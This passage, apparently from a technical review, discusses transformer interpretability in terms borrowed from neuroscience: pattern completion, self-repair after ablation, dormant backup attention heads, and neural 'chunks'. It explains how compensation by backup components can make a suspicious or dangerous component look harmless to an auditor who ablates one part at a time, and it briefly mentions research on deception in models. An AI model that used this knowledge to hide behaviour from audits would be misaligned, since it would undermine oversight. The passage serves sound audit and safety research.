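A transformer can therefore retrieve a pattern from a partial cue, but this does not show that its MLP neurons activate one another. The stored patterns come from the current text, whereas an ensemble is stored in the connections between its cells. Attention compares the query with the keys but builds its output from a separately computed set of vectors, so the output need not resemble the cue. It does this once per layer rather than repeating the step until the result settles. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) classifies the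 link with cortical memory as a functional analogy because the design does not come from a specific biological mechanism.

Language models do something similar to completion when their input is corrupted. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained small transformers on clean number sequences and then corrupted some of the numbers. The models often still predicted the right next number. To find where the recovery happened, they replaced activations from the corrupted run with those from a clean run, one position at a time. In the first layer of a ten-layer model, replacing a corrupted position had about 20 times the effect of replacing an intact one. A few layers later, replacing an intact position had the larger effect. The same shift occurred in pretrained models with up to 32 billion parameters.

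The small models in this experiment had attention blocks but no MLP blocks, so they recovered without any MLP neurons. Groups of neurons may help in the larger models, but the experiment did not test this.

### Self-repair

When researchers remove one component of a transformer in ablation experiments, later components often change in a way that offsets the loss, which is a different kind of interaction from completion. McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of one layer at a time in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model, on 1,209 factual prompts. For attention layers in the middle of the network, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the score that the top prediction would have lost.

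Some of this self-repair came from later attention layers that contributed more than before. The rest came from later MLP layers that normally lower the score of the top prediction and now lowered it less. Earlier researchers had suggested that self-repair was caused by dropout, a method in which developers switch off random parts of a network during training. Dropout cannot be the cause here, because this model was trained without it.

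Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads from several models on ordinary text. The rest of the model usually made up for part of the lost contribution, but the amount varied greatly between tokens and sometimes exceeded the loss. One cause is that a model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before computing the final scores. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves everything else larger. If the right token scores 10, the head contributed 0.5 of that, and the rest grows by 2%, the new score is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69. The score falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. On a rough estimate, this effect alone offset about 30% of a head's direct contribution.

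Rushing and Nanda also found a few neurons in later MLP layers that partly cancel an attention head's output. When the head is removed, these neurons cancel less, which repairs some of the damage. Different neurons did this on different prompts. In one small model, no neuron was among the ten with the largest repair effect on more than 16% of the tokens studied, so an auditor could not rely on a fixed list of repair neurons.

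Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that such units are not reacting to damage. They asked four chat models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two "core" neurons in each that accounted for just over half of the preference for the right answer. They then moved the core neurons in steps from their value on one statement (λ = 1) to their value on its opposite (λ = −1), and measured how much other units contributed to the answer. Each contribution roughly followed a straight line:

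E(λ) = c + γλ.

Lines fitted to three doses predicted the results at two others to within a median of 9% of each unit's range, whereas a backup that starts only when the core fails would give a flat line followed by a rise. Of the 81 units that the core could influence, 52 had a reliably negative slope. These units oppose the core's signal even in the intact model, so removing the signal also removes the opposition.

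*Copy Suppression* (2023) supports this explanation in GPT-2 Small, attributing 39% of the repair after the removal of three name-copying heads to two "negative" heads, which normally work against copying. The straight lines come from a single task, and Ahmad and colleagues chose the units because their outputs promoted or suppressed words about truth and falsehood. The proportion that opposed the core could be quite different in another sample.

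Completion and self-repair require opposite influences. Removing an early member should weaken the later ones in a group that completes itself, whereas in self-repair the later components compensate for the loss. Brains have opposing influences too, since similarly tuned cells in the visual cortex can suppress each other. The redundancy of the "an" group requires neither, because the remaining members may be enough without changing their activity. Shilov and colleagues measured how removing members changed the model's predictions, which doesn't show whether the remaining members' activity changed.

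### Audits that remove one component at a time

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem for auditors with a well-studied circuit in GPT-2 Small. When the model completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three attention heads copy "Mary" to the output. Removing all three reduced Mary's lead over John only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads raised their combined contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. An auditor who removed only the three main heads would conclude that they supplied about 11% of the lead.

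The backups can be even harder to find. Suppose a model's output is the larger of two signals, A = 1 and B = 0.8. Removing B or changing it slightly doesn't affect the output, so B looks irrelevant. But if A is removed, B determines the output. Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of individual components in the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from a component that does nothing.

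To address this, they measure each head's effect with and without the main heads, then rank the heads by how much their effect grows when the main heads are removed. This ranking scored 0.94 at identifying the known backups, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67. The ranking agreed with a separate measure of repair in 11 of 12 further tests, but the average correlation was only 0.12. The method also needs two runs per candidate, which is easy for the 141 other heads in GPT-2 Small, but testing the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B would take about 918,000 runs for each prompt.

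Rushing and Nanda are less worried about ordinary circuit analysis. A few components matter far more than the rest, so partial repair rarely changes which ones an analyst would pick out. This is reassuring for an auditor who wants to find the main parts of a known mechanism, but much less so for one who wants to show that a suspicious component is harmless. A small effect could mean either that the component does little or that others compensated for it. Repair could also reduce the measured effect of a real neuron group below the cut-off for necessity. An engineer who removes a group to stop a dangerous behaviour should therefore search the altered model again for anything that now produces the same behaviour.

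### What full access changes

Neuroscientists study ensembles partly because they can record only a small sample of the cells in a brain, and because the same cell responds differently each time an animal sees the same image. Averaging nine cells with the same signal and independent noise cuts the noise to a third. An auditor with a model's weights can record every neuron, and running the same text with the same intervention gives the same activations, apart from rounding. McGrath and colleagues add that researchers know every parameter and can carry out long chains of interventions quickly. Sampling and noise are therefore not good reasons to group neurons in a model.

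Even with exact measurements, there are other reasons to study groups of neurons. Some computations, such as the addition dials, use many neurons, and ablating neurons one at a time would still miss a redundant group. An auditor also has to explain why a model's activations differ between two texts about the same thing.

Examples from biology suggest that access to a system's parts isn't enough to explain its behaviour. He et al. cite the worm *C. elegans*, whose neurons and connections researchers have mapped in full without being able to explain its behaviour from the map. They also cite flocks of birds, where one rule is that each bird steers towards the average heading of its neighbours. Nobody could discover that rule by studying a single bird.

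### Population units borrowed from neuroscience

He et al. recommend neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis: what a system computes, by what algorithm, and in which physical parts. They argue that research on deception in models has concentrated on the parts and neglected the first level, including what would count as deception in a model. Directions also have a background in neuroscience. He et al. trace representation engineering, which locates and edits the representations of concepts, to the "Hopfieldian" view in neuroscience, which resembles the population doctrine.

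Wu, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking*, propose a different unit, the chunk. It consists of a subset C of a network's units, their average activity m when some concept is present, and a tolerance Δ. An activation vector h belongs to the chunk if

‖h_C − m‖² / d ≤ Δ,

where h_C is the part of h in the subset and d is the total number of units. A chunk is therefore a region around a typical pattern, whereas a linear probe has no upper limit. If m is (2, 2), an activation of (6, 6) may fall outside the chunk, even though a probe along the same direction would score it three times as high.

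To find the chunk for "cheese" in Llama-3-8B, the researchers averaged the activations at many occurrences of the word and kept the coordinates that stayed close to their average. Chunks found this way detected their words well in every layer, and better than individual SAE entries did. Setting a chunk's coordinates to their average values made the model more likely to write about the topic, and setting them to zero could make it avoid the word. A version of the method without labels learned 2,000 typical patterns per layer from Jane Austen's *Emma*.

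The 4,096 "neurons" that Wu and colleagues used are coordinates of the residual stream, whose axes are largely arbitrary, so they are a different kind of unit from MLP neurons. The rule can also admit a coordinate that hardly changes on any text, because its value is always close to its average. The comparison with SAEs is uneven too, because it sets a pattern over many coordinates against single entries. The proposal would be more useful to auditors if someone repeated the work on MLP activations and required a group's members to behave differently when the concept is absent.

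### A partial-stimulation test

The direct way to test for pattern completion is to stimulate part of a known group and see whether the rest becomes active. The "an" group is a good candidate. An experimenter could take sentences that end in "a", set the members in layers 2 and 5 to the activations they have after "an", and record the members in layers 8, 12, 13 and 14. Each recorded neuron would get a score of

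(a_s − a₀) / (a₁ − a₀),

where a₀ is its activation after "a", a₁ is its activation after "an", and a_s is its activation after "a" with the other two stimulated. A score of 1 would mean full completion, 0 would mean no effect, and a negative score would mean suppression. If a neuron's activation is normally 0.2 after "a" and 4.2 after "an", and stimulation raises it from 0.2 to 0.6, the score is 0.1.

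Stimulating random neurons in layers 2 and 5 by the same amounts would show whether the choice of neurons matters. Recording neurons outside the group would show whether the stimulation disturbs the whole model. If the experimenter also tried several strengths, a sudden jump in the response would resemble the threshold that some cortical experiments found, while a steady rise would suggest that the early neurons just pass a signal forward. Even a jump would not mean that the group sustains its own activity, because no signal returns to layers 2 and 5 at that token.

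The reverse experiment would be just as informative. On sentences that end in "an", the experimenter could set the two early neurons to the values they take after "a" and see whether activation in the later four falls. The later four may well stay active, because every layer can read the current word from the residual stream. The six neurons would then be detecting the same word separately, and an auditor would have to monitor their total activation because the early neurons would not control the rest.

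No published study seems to have run this test on a known neuron group in a transformer, although one could exist. The causal tests that Shilov and colleagues describe all remove neurons. Wu and colleagues set every coordinate of a chunk at once, which leaves no unstimulated part to observe.

The dose experiment by Ahmad and colleagues comes closest. Besides the 52 units that opposed the core neurons, the researchers found 16 whose contributions rose and fell with the core's signal, as completion would require. But nobody had shown that those 16 units and the core form a group, and the researchers measured the units' effects on the answer, not their activity. The match between a core neuron's output vector and another unit's input weights predicted the strength of the influence between them, with a rank correlation of 0.73, but not its sign. An auditor could use the same calculation to choose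 which few of the thousands of known groups are most worth stimulating.

In a related experiment, Rushing and Nanda added an attention head's output back into the residual stream that the same head reads, which creates a loop the model does not normally have. Some heads then contributed more to the prediction and others less. One head in GPT-2 Medium weakened in proportion to how much of its own output the researchers added, whereas a self-completing ensemble would have strengthened.
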